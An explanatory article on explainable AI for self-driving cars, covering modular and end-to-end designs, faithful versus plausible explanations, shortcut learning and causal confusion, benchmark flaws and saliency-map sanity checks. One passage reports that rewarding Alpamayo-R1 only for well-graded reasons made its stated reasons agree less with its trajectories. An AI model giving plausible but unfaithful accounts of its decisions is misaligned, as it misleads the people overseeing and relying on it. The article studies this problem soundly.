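# Explainable AI for autonomous driving: why driving models are opaque and what useful explanations require

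## How a self-driving car decides, and what counts as an explanation

Explainable AI for autonomous driving is research that tries to explain, in terms people can understand, what a self-driving car's software does and why. The field exists because these cars increasingly run on deep neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes far more from millions or billions of numbers set during training than from rules a programmer wrote. An engineer can print out all of those numbers and still not know why the car braked. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) broadly defines an explanation as a piece of information that intelligibly gives a reason, or part of a reason, for an outcome, in text, speech or pictures. The definition does not require the reason to be the real one or specify who must find it intelligible.

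### From the camera to the brakes

Suppose a car is driving down a city street at about 30 km/h and brakes shortly before a pedestrian crossing. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024), a review of 84 publications, describes the traditional design, in which the software reaches this decision in stages. Perception first turns camera images, often combined with data from radar and lidar (a laser scanner), into a description of the scene: a crossing 18 metres ahead, a person at the kerb and another car in front. Prediction then estimates where everyone will go next, and here it gives a fair chance that the person will step out. The planner, which already has a route to the destination, chooses a behaviour, in this case giving way, and then works out an exact path that the car can physically follow without hitting anything. Control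 turns that path into brake pressure and steering.

The path is a trajectory, a list of positions the car should reach at set times. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, write it as

$$\mathbf{a}_t = \{(x_i, y_i)\}_{i=1}^{\Phi}$$

where *t* is the present moment, each pair is a point on the road and Φ is the number of future steps. For the braking car the points bunch together near the crossing, because the car covers less ground in each interval.

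Researchers commonly score a driving model by comparing its trajectory with the one a vehicle actually drove in the same recording. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between matching points:

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{\Phi}\sum_{i=1}^{\Phi} \lVert \hat{p}_i - p_i \rVert$$

with p̂ for the model's points and p for the recorded ones. Take some invented figures. After one, two, three and four seconds a human driver was 8, 13, 16 and 16 metres along the road, so the car stopped short of the crossing at 18 metres. Model A proposes 8, 14, 19 and 22 metres. The gaps are 0, 1, 3 and 6 metres, the ADE is 2.5 metres, and the car drives onto the crossing. Model B proposes 7, 11, 12.5 and 12.5 metres. Its ADE is also 2.5 metres, and all it does wrong is stop early.

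The score measures how closely the model's trajectory matches one recorded drive, which is only loosely related to safety. *WOD-E2E* (Xu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a Waymo dataset of situations that make up less than 0.03% of daily driving, notes that such scores often fail in those rare situations. A more flattering version, minADE, lets the model propose several trajectories and counts only the closest one. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on its driving model of that name, a small version of the model scored 0.955 metres on the best of six trajectories over six seconds. In a separate evaluation, the most likely trajectory from a model of the same size was off by 2.12 metres.

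### Three designs

In a modular design, engineers build and test each stage separately. The outputs passed between stages form a record that can help explain what the car did. If the car braked for no visible reason, an engineer can check whether the perception output contained a pedestrian who was not there. However, the car can reason only about what its engineers thought to list. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) gives the example of a ball in the road. A human driver expects a child to follow it, but a modular car can use that clue only if someone decided beforehand that perception should detect balls. Errors in one stage also affect later stages. According to *UnsDrive* (2026), modular systems offer interpretability but suffer from mismatches between stages and from errors that build up over time.

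An end-to-end driving model replaces the stages with one network that goes from sensor data to a trajectory or directly to the controls. Training adjusts the whole network at once, so it can learn to use the ball or a pedestrian's posture as cues even if nobody has named them. The network also need not store "pedestrian" in a separate place. Kuznietsov and colleagues judge such networks to be much less interpretable than modular systems, with errors that are harder to trace.

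A vision-language-action (VLA) model reads camera images, writes text about the scene and outputs a trajectory. *Alpamayo-R1* follows a fixed order. It takes in the images and the car's recent motion, then writes its reasons, then outputs 64 future positions a tenth of a second apart, with each part depending on everything before it. At an all-way stop, the model wrote that it was stopping for the stop sign and oncoming traffic, and that it had to yield because of a black SUV and a white pickup truck. Hu and colleagues also describe a version in which a slower language model advises a separate planner, which produces the trajectory.

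Commercial cars do not fit neatly into any of the three. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the system behind its driverless taxis. One part turns camera, lidar and radar data into named objects and also into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the scene without naming its contents. A vision-language model handles rare situations, such as when a burning vehicle leaves the lane clear but the car should still turn round. A decoder uses the output of both parts to generate trajectories, and a separate layer checks them. Waymo trains this model end to end, as the carmaker Tesla and the British company Wayve do with theirs. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* emphasizes this similarity.

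Waymo nevertheless warns in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that pure end-to-end networks risk "black box failures", and says that its checking layer tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, similarly argues in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models hallucinate and a car has no refresh button. Waymo is arguing against its competitors' designs, though the engineering point is reasonable. But a layer that blocks a dangerous trajectory does not explain why the model proposed it. And since the decoder receives embeddings as well as named objects, a list of the objects may leave out whatever made the car brake.

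### Who has to respond

What people need to know about the braking depends partly on whether they have to respond to it. Engineers usually classify vehicles by the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) levels of automation. At level 2, driver assistance, the car can steer and brake, but the driver has to watch the road throughout and correct the car when needed. At level 3, as Kuznietsov and colleagues explain, drivers may do other things while the car stays within the conditions it was designed for, but they must be ready to take over if the system fails or those conditions end. At levels 4 and 5, nobody in the car has to be ready to take over.

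When a level 2 car brakes at the crossing, its driver has only moments to decide whether to override it, so an explanation that takes longer than that to read is a distraction. A passenger in a driverless taxi may have plenty of time to read one but no way to intervene. If the braking was a mistake, the company's engineers must act on it, and perhaps an investigator months later.

### Two answers to "why did it brake?"

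People can see a black-box model's inputs and outputs but cannot readily understand its internal computation. End-to-end driving models are the standard example because of how they represent a scene and what they learn from. Researchers can analyse such a model from outside without changing it, which gives a post-hoc explanation, such as a heat map of the parts of the image that most affected the braking. Or they can build a model whose structure shows how inputs lead to outputs, such as a decision tree that brakes when a pedestrian is closer than some threshold. Kuznietsov and colleagues call this interpretable by design. Post-hoc methods work on almost any model, but the explanation is separate from the model and can misdescribe it. To make a model interpretable by design, engineers need to choose meaningful categories in advance, which raises the same problem as the ball example.

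The model writes its reasons before it produces the trajectory, so they are not post-hoc explanations in the ordinary sense, but they do not expose the computation either. In *Alpamayo-R1*, the part that generates the trajectory has access to both the written reasons and the processed images, so the car could in principle brake because of something in the images that the text never mentions.

Suppose the passenger asks why the car braked. One possible answer is that a pedestrian was about to step onto the crossing. Another is that the car in front had its brake lights on, and the model has learned to slow down when it detects brake lights near painted stripes. The passenger can see the pedestrian and will accept the first answer because it is plausible, but it may not be faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper on language software whose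 terms researchers now use widely, defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process.

A counterfactual test can often distinguish a faithful explanation from one that is only plausible. An engineer edits the pedestrian out of the recorded frames and runs the model again, then restores the pedestrian and edits out the brake lights. If the car still brakes without the pedestrian but drives on without the brake lights, the explanation that cites the brake lights is the faithful one. The car may then fail to stop for a pedestrian at a crossing when there is no traffic ahead, a flaw the plausible explanation would have hidden. But if either cue is enough on its own to make the car brake, it will still brake when they are removed one at a time, and a careless engineer would conclude that neither mattered.

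Asking people whether an explanation seems right does not help to test its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who could judge this would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They apply the same standard to models that are supposedly interpretable by design, whose interpretability is "a claim until proven otherwise". Many researchers thought attention, which weights some parts of a network's input more than others, was such a built-in explanation until experiments in 2019 cast doubt on it. Jacovi and Goldberg also think a strict yes-or-no standard is hopeless because any explanation simplifies, and they want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for particular models and kinds of input. That seems right for driving, where a method that is dependable on motorways and poor at crossings could still be useful if people know where it is dependable.

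Fluent text makes the problem worse. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train language models pushes the models' explanations of themselves towards plausibility, and that most evaluations also reward plausibility. NVIDIA saw a version of this when it trained *Alpamayo-R1* further, rewarding it only for how highly its reasons were graded. The average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the score for agreement between the reasons and the trajectory fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Adding a reward for agreement raised that score to 0.85 and left the grade at 4.5. This is an improvement, but agreement is weaker than faithfulness. A model that writes "slowing for the pedestrian" and then slows is consistent, even if it slowed because of another car's brake lights.

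### From heat maps to sentences

In the late 2010s, explaining a driving network mostly meant highlighting the parts of the image it attended to, using attention maps and similar pictures. *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems* (Zablocki et al., 2021) reviews these methods. BDD-X, a 2018 dataset, had already paired driving video with a small set of human-written explanations. Language models then made it easier to produce such explanations in bulk, and systems such as DriveGPT4 began giving reasons for their own decisions in ordinary sentences. For Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA assembled 700,000 video segments with structured reasons. Its successor for use inside the car, described in NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), writes reasons "only when needed", to save computing power during routine driving. This refers to what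 the model needs in order to drive, so a passenger may well be curious about a routine stop for which it wrote nothing.

### Why a correct account may not be enough

Even if engineers solve all this and can state exactly what made the car brake, the argument at issue in this field is that their explanation will be useful only if it also suits the person receiving it, the limits of a moving vehicle and the institutions that have to act on it. The recipients are drivers, passengers, engineers, investigators, regulators and the public. Omeiza and colleagues sort them into end-users and society, technical groups, and regulators together with insurers, and argue that the level of detail, type of explanation and delivery should vary with the recipient and the purpose. "Slowing for a pedestrian" may be all a passenger wants, but it doesn't help an engineer who needs to know which internal signal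 changed and in which frame.

Several sources support the argument, some more strongly than others. Kuznietsov and colleagues complain that researchers tend to present a plot or a decision tree "as is", without asking how to communicate it. *NARRATE* (2026), a dataset of Australian drivers' explanations of their own decisions, starts from the position that content, timing, medium and context all affect comprehension, workload and trust. The institutional part of the argument has the least evidence from driving. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026), which concerns organisations that use AI in general, treats explaining an AI result as teamwork in which management has to support conventions about when staff may look for an explanation and how long they can spend on it. This would plausibly apply to a company reviewing a bad braking decision, but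 researchers still have to show that it does.

The argument could be wrong, since drivers might do just as well without explanations, or regulators might get what they need from crash records and a checking layer like Waymo's. Designing explanations around users can also easily turn into designing them to please users. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights sensible-looking words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because they would learn to distrust the model when the highlights look silly, but they would learn nothing about how the model reached its answer. A study in which drivers perform better with an explanation therefore shows that the explanation is useful, but researchers would still need to test whether it is faithful to how the model decided.

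## Why learned driving models are hard to interpret

A planner written by hand contains code that stops the car if the light is red and the car has not crossed the stop line. An engineer can find that code, read it and change it. A trained network has no such code because its behaviour comes from numbers called weights. Training starts with arbitrary weights and adjusts them gradually until the network's output scores well on the training data. The weights that affect what the network does at red lights also affect what it does everywhere else, so nobody can look up the red-light behaviour or edit it on its own.

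Even a very small network's weights are hard to interpret. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner that uses no camera images. Its input is 21 numbers, which describe the car's recent motion and whether it should go left, right or straight on, and it passes them through two layers of 512 units. The planner has about 283,000 weights, and an engineer learns more from the short list of inputs than from any of them. The list shows, for example, that the planner cannot have braked in response to a pedestrian in an image. Such explanations are harder to rule out for a model with eight cameras.

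### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Each neuron in a network computes a single number. An engineer might examine what makes each neuron respond, but the results are hard to interpret because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) attributes this to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by making the features share dimensions.

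A toy case shows how the sharing works. Suppose a network has two neurons but needs to represent three features: a red light, a cyclist and roadworks. It can give each feature its own direction, 120 degrees apart:

$$\text{red light}=(1,\;0)\qquad \text{cyclist}=(-0.5,\;0.87)\qquad \text{roadworks}=(-0.5,\;-0.87)$$

To check for a feature, a later layer multiplies the two neurons' values by the two numbers for that feature and adds the results. If there is only a cyclist, the sum is 1 for the cyclist and −0.5 for each of the other two features, and the network can discard negative sums. So two neurons can represent three features. But an engineer who watches only the first neuron sees −0.5 for both a cyclist and roadworks, and cannot tell them apart.

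The arrangement also has a drawback for the network, because when a red light and a cyclist appear together, each gets a reading of only 0.5. Sharing therefore works best for features that rarely occur together, which suggests that the representation is least clear for unusual combinations. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) studies a driving model whose planner has an internal state of 384 numbers, and nobody supplies a list of the features they represent. Both papers use sparse autoencoders, small networks that try to separate the features again.

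### Merged stages and rare scenes

An engineer can test a separate perception module by measuring how often it misses a pedestrian 40 metres away in rain, and can set a pass mark. Motzkus and Bernhard point out that merging the modules into one network removes the interfaces that made such tests possible. When the merged network produces a bad trajectory, developers collect more data and retrain it, often several times, guided mainly by their best guesses about what went wrong.

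Some end-to-end models still produce intermediate results that an engineer can read. VAD, a research model, outputs the objects and road edges it has detected along with its planned trajectory, but the planner may not depend much on those detections.

People usually judge opaque machines by their behavior. A passenger whose car has stopped at two hundred crossings expects it to stop at the next one, which is reasonable if the next one is similar. But a model that brakes for brake lights instead of pedestrians would have the same record as long as the two appear together, and a thousand more such recordings would not expose the error. The rare situations in WOD-E2E are so uncommon that a model could mishandle all of them and still be right more than 99.97% of the time. A good record is therefore least informative about rare situations, where people most need to know what the model has learned.

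### Shortcuts in imitation learning

The brake-light rule relies on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data without being its cause. Shortcuts are a particular danger in imitation learning, where a network learns to copy recorded human driving.

Suppose a car waits 30 seconds at a red light and is recorded at 10 frames a second, which gives 300 frames. The driver brakes in every frame except the last, when the light turns green and the driver accelerates. A model that ignores the light and repeats the driver's previous action is right on 299 frames. A model that uses the light but misreads it in one frame out of a hundred is right on 297, so it scores lower on these frames.

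A model that copies the last action is useless on the road. In the recording, that action was always the human driver's, so one frame after the light changes, the driver is already accelerating and copying is correct again. When the model drives, it copies its own last action, so it keeps braking and the car never leaves the light. "Stopped for the red light" would be a plausible explanation throughout the 30 seconds, but it would never be faithful, since the model is copying its last action rather than responding to the light. The same difficulty arises with models that write out their reasons.

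The traffic-light case comes from Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. They expect a model to copy the previous action when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the model can recover the previous action from its inputs, for example by comparing two successive images. They trained imitators on six simulated robot tasks and measured how well a separate network could predict each action from the nine before it. In every task, the imitator's actions were more predictable than the expert's. Imitators with more predictable actions tended to perform worse, and some of the simulated robots never started moving.

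Cars in simulation do the same thing. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) counted drives that ended because the car stopped and never moved again, which it calls the inertia problem. The problem became more prominent with more training data, which makes sense if most of the extra data is ordinary driving, where copying is correct.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) introduced the more general idea of causal confusion. In its example, a camera shows both the road and the dashboard, where a lamp lights up whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on these images can learn to brake when the lamp is on. It predicts the driver's braking in the recordings well, but it has mistaken an effect of braking for the cause. If engineers cover the dashboard, the network has less information and has to learn from what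 is on the road, such as a pedestrian.

In their notation, *X* is what the model observes and *A* is what the expert does. Training on recordings teaches the network the left-hand quantity below, when it needs the right-hand one:

$$p(A \mid X)\qquad\text{and}\qquad p(A \mid do(X))$$

The left side is the probability of an action when *X* happens to occur. The *do* on the right means that someone sets *X* deliberately. In the recordings, a lit lamp goes with braking because the previous moment affects both. If someone switched the lamp on by hand on an empty road, the driver would not brake, and the confusion would be obvious. The recordings contain no such experiment, so a network that uses the lamp can fit them as well as one that uses the pedestrian.

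Extra information can make a model drive worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier driving experiment in a realistic video game that compared two networks, identical except that only one received the car's past path. That network predicted held-out recordings better, but it drove little more than half as far as the other and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4. The collision counts varied a lot between runs, and the history could have done harm in more than one way. De Haan and colleagues' own Atari experiments are cleaner because they controlled the extra information, printing a symbol for the player's previous action on the screen. In Pong, the network that saw the symbol predicted the demonstrations better but played worse.

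They propose finding the true causes by intervening, either by letting candidate models act and scoring the results or by asking an expert what to do in selected situations. Researchers have since tried many remedies, but Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in the robotics paper *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, find that each addressed its own version of the problem and that none has been shown to transfer to another, except repeatedly asking an expert, which is expensive. They also mention a rival diagnosis called covariate shift, in which the model's own small errors carry it into situations that its training data do not cover. The difference matters for explanation because a causally confused model relies on the wrong cue even in familiar scenes, whereas a model affected only by covariate shift may use the right cues until it drifts off course.

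### High scores without looking

Shortcuts can also produce good benchmark results. In an open-loop test, a model outputs a trajectory for a recorded moment, but the trajectory has no effect on the rest of the recording. In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the car according to the model's output and gives the model new images from the car's new position. For several years, researchers compared end-to-end models mainly with open-loop tests on nuScenes, a dataset of about 1,000 scenes from Boston and Singapore.

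The cameraless planner that Zhai and colleagues built had an average error of 0.29 metres on nuScenes, compared with 0.37 for VAD, which uses cameras. The cameraless planner collided slightly more often, in 0.19% of samples against 0.14%, a difference of two or three samples out of 4,819. The route command also helped it. The standard procedure sets the command to "turn left" when the recorded car moves more than two metres to the left in the next three seconds, which reveals part of the path the planner has to predict. Zhai and colleagues call their planner an "impractical toy" and blame the evaluation for its good result.

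In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed the car's past path from the inputs, leaving its current motion (its "ego status") and the route command. They then altered VAD's inputs to see which ones its trajectories depended on.

| What the planner received | Average error | Collisions | Crossed the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
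| Nothing but current speed, driving straight on | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Current motion and route command, no camera | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD with normal inputs | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD with blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| VAD with its speed reading halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% |

When VAD was given blank images, its object detection score fell to zero, but its trajectories barely changed on average. An engineer who had read its list of detected objects as the reasons for its trajectory would usually have been wrong. The speed result is less concerning, since any planner should respond to speed. The images did matter in some scenes, because collisions rose by more than half without them. Those scenes were too few to affect the average much, as 73.9% of nuScenes is driving straight ahead.

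*NAVSIM* (2024) was a direct response. It takes the route command from the map of lanes instead of the driver's future path, and it replaces distance from the human trajectory with a score for what would happen if the car followed the model's trajectory for four seconds:

$$\text{score}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

NC stands for causing no collision, DAC for staying on the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for keeping a safe time gap and C for comfort. Hitting a pedestrian reduces NC, and therefore the whole score, to zero. The benchmark also drops scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed and direction, which cut that strategy's score from 79% to 22%. A planner with only ego status and the route command reached 65.6, while the models with cameras all scored above 83. Models now seemed to need camera input to do well.

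A driving model needs to know the road to score well on a benchmark, but it may not need to know the current traffic. In *Driving on Memory* (2026), Löwens, Funke and Condurache replaced a leading planner's camera input with stored memories of earlier drives past the same spot. A memory can show that there is a crossing ahead but not whether anyone is on it now. The planner scored 91.1 on NAVSIM with memories, 93.7 with cameras and 72.9 with neither. In most of the cases they examined where it stopped at a crosswalk or a red light, the car was already braking when the test began, so its motion indicated that it should stop. The planner also drove more cautiously with memories, which is enough to avoid many collisions over four seconds.

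A high NAVSIM score therefore cannot show that a model responds to traffic, although this does not prove that models with cameras ignore it. Scoring well without cameras is harder on Bench2Drive, where cars start from a standstill and drive whole routes in closed loop. The memory planner's driving score there was 34.7, compared with 61.0 for the same planner with cameras. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) accordingly treats open-loop scores only as auxiliary indicators.

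Closed-loop tests also expose failures that have little to do with traffic. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, collected 269 turns from three simulators built from real driving recordings. Four leading models succeeded on 86–95% of turns in NAVSIM. In closed loop, those four and two others passed 36% on average, although the recorded human drives passed 88–100%. Covariate shift looks like the better explanation here. Inside junctions, one model's plans strayed from a narrow corridor around the human path in 2–3% of frames when the model started from positions the human driver had reached, and in 12% when it started from positions it had reached by itself.

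Gagvani and colleagues ran 9,000 images from WOD-E2E through a driving model, pairing each image with three route commands and two motion histories, and calculated how much of the variation in the model's internal features came from each input. The image alone accounted for 14.3%, the route command for 26.1% and past motion for 24.0%. Another 18.5% came from the image in combination with the other inputs, so this model clearly uses its camera. The exact shares depend on which commands and histories the researchers chose, and a feature can vary without changing the trajectory.

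### Not understood, not predictable, not verified

People who call driving models black boxes may be making any of three complaints, each with a different remedy. The model is not understood if nobody can explain how its inputs lead to its outputs. It is not predictable if people cannot tell what it will do in a new situation. It is not verified if nobody has shown, by testing or proof, that it meets a stated requirement under stated conditions.

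Anyone who has seen the copying model fail at the red light a few times can easily predict what it will do, even without knowing how it works. A written rule to brake hard when a pedestrian is less than 10 metres away is easy to both understand and predict. But the rule is dangerous at 50 km/h, because a car braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, still needs about 12 metres to stop. The flaw is easy to find because the rule is readable, but finding it still requires someone to calculate the stopping distance.

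Gao and colleagues found that driving models can fail unpredictably. When they started the same turns from eight slightly different positions or speeds, most of the models passed from some starts and failed from others on 23–41% of the turns. Ten metres before the junction, the successful and unsuccessful drives mostly looked alike. When the researchers rotated the car by four degrees at the junction entry, three of the models failed between a fifth and a third of the turns they had otherwise passed. Passengers could not have used a correct explanation of the models' cues for turning to predict which attempts would fail.

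Engineers can verify a driving model without understanding how it works. A checking layer like Waymo's works the same way whatever produced the trajectory, and a company can compare its vehicles' crash rate with that of human drivers. Explanations help mostly by suggesting what to test. For instance, an engineer who suspects the brake-light shortcut can test the model at a crossing with no traffic ahead.

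### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Duke computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that when the stakes are high, developers should build models people can understand instead of trying to explain black boxes. A post-hoc explanation that matched the black box perfectly would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the black box. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the person relying on it does not know which.

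Rudin argues that black boxes, usually defended for their accuracy, are often no more accurate than interpretable models when the data consist of meaningful variables. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A short list of rules using age, sex and number of previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately. She expects such results more generally because, when many different models fit a dataset about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. Some of those models may also rely on shortcuts, and a developer who can read them has a better chance of rejecting the one that uses the dashboard lamp.

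It is harder to write understandable rules for camera images than for variables like age and previous offences. In *NAVSIM* the input includes eight camera images of 1920 by 1080 pixels, or almost 50 million numbers at each moment, and a rule about whether one particular pixel is dark means nothing to anyone. Wen and colleagues note that causal methods mostly assume someone has already separated the relevant variables, whereas a model given images must first infer them. For some image tasks, Rudin suggests a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of stored examples, but naming a bird is a much narrower job than deciding what matters in a street.

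The reply is convincing for perception and much weaker for planning. Once perception has produced a list of objects and lanes, the planner has meaningful variables to work with, and hand-written rules can do well with them. Löwens and colleagues list a rule-based planner that scores 89.1 on NAVSIM, higher than several networks that plan from camera images. The planner had two advantages, because it received the true positions of everything around it and NAVSIM's scoring method comes from the same planner. Still, the result suggests that much of the opacity in planning is a design choice. Engineers who choose the readable planner give up cues that nobody thought to name, such as the ball in the road, and they still depend on a perception network they cannot read. If that network misses a pedestrian, they can trace the car's failure to stop to the missing entry in the object list, but they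 still have to find out why the network missed the pedestrian.

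## Tracing a decision to image regions and internal features

To find out why a network missed a pedestrian, or why it braked for one, engineers often start by marking the parts of the camera image that affected the output. The result is a heat map, or saliency map, in which brighter areas supposedly mattered more. Newer methods list the internal features that were active when the network chose a trajectory. Both kinds of explanation are post-hoc and can be wrong, so the most informative studies also change the image or the features and check whether the output changes.

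### Building a heat map

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced a widely used method for networks with convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers for how strongly the filter responded in each part of the image. Grad-CAM takes the last convolutional layer and works out how much the output would change if the values in each feature map rose slightly:

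$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Here *y* is the output in question, such as how hard the car brakes, *A* with the index *k* is one feature map, *i* and *j* pick out a cell in its grid, and *Z* is the number of cells. The weight α is therefore the average effect of that feature map on braking. Grad-CAM then multiplies each feature map by its weight and adds them up, and the ReLU function replaces any negative total with zero:

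$$L = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\right)$$

In an invented example, one feature map has the value 4 at the kerb, where a pedestrian is standing, and another has the value 3 at the car in front. If their weights are 0.1 and 0.5, the heat map shows 0.4 at the kerb and 1.5 at the car, so an engineer would start to suspect that the car's brake lights triggered the braking. A third feature map has the value 2 on an empty stretch of lane and a weight of −0.4. The heat map replaces the total there, −0.8, with zero, so it doesn't show this evidence against braking.

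The heatmap is also coarse. In two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid had 14 by 14 cells. On a 1920 by 1080 camera image, each cell would cover about 137 by 77 pixels, enough to contain both a distant pedestrian and the painted stripes at their feet.

### Early tests on driving networks

Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network ... Steers a Car*, applied a simpler method to PilotNet, an NVIDIA network that turned each front-camera image into a steering command. They averaged the feature maps in each of its five convolutional layers. They then enlarged the top layer's average to the size of the one below, multiplied the two, and repeated this down to the image. The resulting maps highlighted lane markings, the bases of cars and, in one scene, the grass at the edge of the road. On a monitor in the test car, the map also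 highlighted a half-hidden construction vehicle, although the researchers believed that PilotNet's training data had included nothing like it.

This method leaves out the later layers that turn features into steering, so its output does not depend on the steering command. To test whether the bright regions affected steering, the team widened them by 30 pixels and slid them sideways while the background stayed still, then moved the background while the regions stayed still. Across 200 images, moving the bright regions changed the steering nearly as much as moving the whole image, while moving the background had a much smaller effect. This is good evidence that the regions controlled the steering. But the researchers moved all the bright regions together, so the test does not separate the effect of the lane markings from that of the parked cars.

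In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) used a network that divided each image into 200 cells and gave each cell an attention weight. They grouped the highly weighted areas into blobs, blacked out each blob in turn and measured the effect on the steering prediction. On two datasets, 62% and 58% of the blobs were spurious, meaning they had no real effect on the steering. For example, the network attended to trees and bushes in places where road signs commonly appear, which is sensible behaviour for a mechanism that selects what the rest of the network should examine.

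The percentages could be too high or too low. A black patch is unlike anything in normal driving, so the network may have reacted to the patch itself, which would make an irrelevant blob look important. Blacking out one blob at a time can also miss cues that substitute for each other, such as two lane markings. In addition, most of the recordings were of motorway driving in clear daylight. Even so, filtering out the spurious blobs gave simpler maps, and the attention mechanism did not make the steering less accurate.

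### Sanity checks

Heat maps are persuasive partly because they tend to highlight sensible objects. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps reflect what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output down, and redrew the map each time. Since this erases what the network learned, a map that depends on that learning should change drastically. Maps from Grad-CAM and plain gradients did change. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM, which produce sharper pictures, gave the same maps no matter how many layers the researchers randomized.

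"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also tested networks trained on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 0 might carry the label 7. The networks memorised more than 95% of these labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of the handwritten digit, as if its shape had been the reason for the answer.

Some of the maps looked very much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without using a trained model. This is a particular worry in driving, where lane markings, kerbs and vehicles all have strong edges. An edge detector would have found most of what PilotNet's maps highlighted. It would probably also have found the crosswalk line that PilotNet's map ignored, which is weak evidence in the map's favour. The shifting experiment is much stronger evidence.

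People are not good at judging by eye whether an explanation image reflects what a network learned. In a user study by Selvaraju and colleagues, Guided Grad-CAM helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one even when both gave the same answers. Yet Guided Grad-CAM is one of the methods that failed the randomisation test, which compares a working network with a scrambled one. The results are compatible because the users were not making that comparison. Together, they show that an image can help people choose between networks without reliably showing what either one learned.

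*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) finds that the results of these sanity checks depend on the images used, and points out that nobody knows what the correct map should look like. Guided Backprop passed when each image contained several objects and only one determined the right answer. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends both tests to object detectors, which are closer to what a car uses. Failing a test is a good reason to distrust a method for that kind of image, but passing shows only that the map depends on what the network learned.

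### Where the model is sensitive

If a Grad-CAM map of the braking decision is brightest at the crossing, the network may have responded to the pedestrian, the painted stripes or a shadow. The map looks the same in each case. It also does not show what the network identified the object as, since a network that identified the pedestrian as a post could highlight the same pixels. Because the weights measure the effect of very small changes, an engineer cannot use them to determine what the car would do if the pedestrian were gone.

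Some causes of a driving decision have no specific location in the image for a heat map to highlight. Motzkus and Bernhard mention lighting, weather and the car's own speed, as well as features whose heat map covers everything except the object they represent. In one of the driving models they studied, the image-processing layers can also produce a strong false signal in the centre of the heat map that hides the real one.

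Attention maps have similar problems, and the best test of them in driving comes from Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*. They used PlanT 2.0, a planner that receives a list of nearby objects instead of camera images, so they could delete one object and leave everything else exactly as it was. In more than 80,000 simulated scenes, they deleted each object in turn and scored its relevance:

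$$R_o=\max\left(\frac{\Delta v_o}{2.0\ \text{m/s}},\ \frac{\text{ADE}_o}{1.5\ \text{m}}\right)$$

The first fraction uses the change in planned speed, and the second uses the average shift in the planned path. An object counts as relevant if its score is above 1. If deleting a cyclist raises the planned speed by 3 metres per second and shifts the path by an average of 0.3 metres, the score is 1.5, so the cyclist is relevant.

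No method of adding up the attention weights identified every relevant object, and settings that missed fewer relevant objects also flagged many more irrelevant ones. Attention identified relevant objects well on straight roads with a single lane in each direction, but less well on multi-lane roads and at intersections, where an explanation is more likely to be needed. Weights from the last layer alone, a common choice, did worst.

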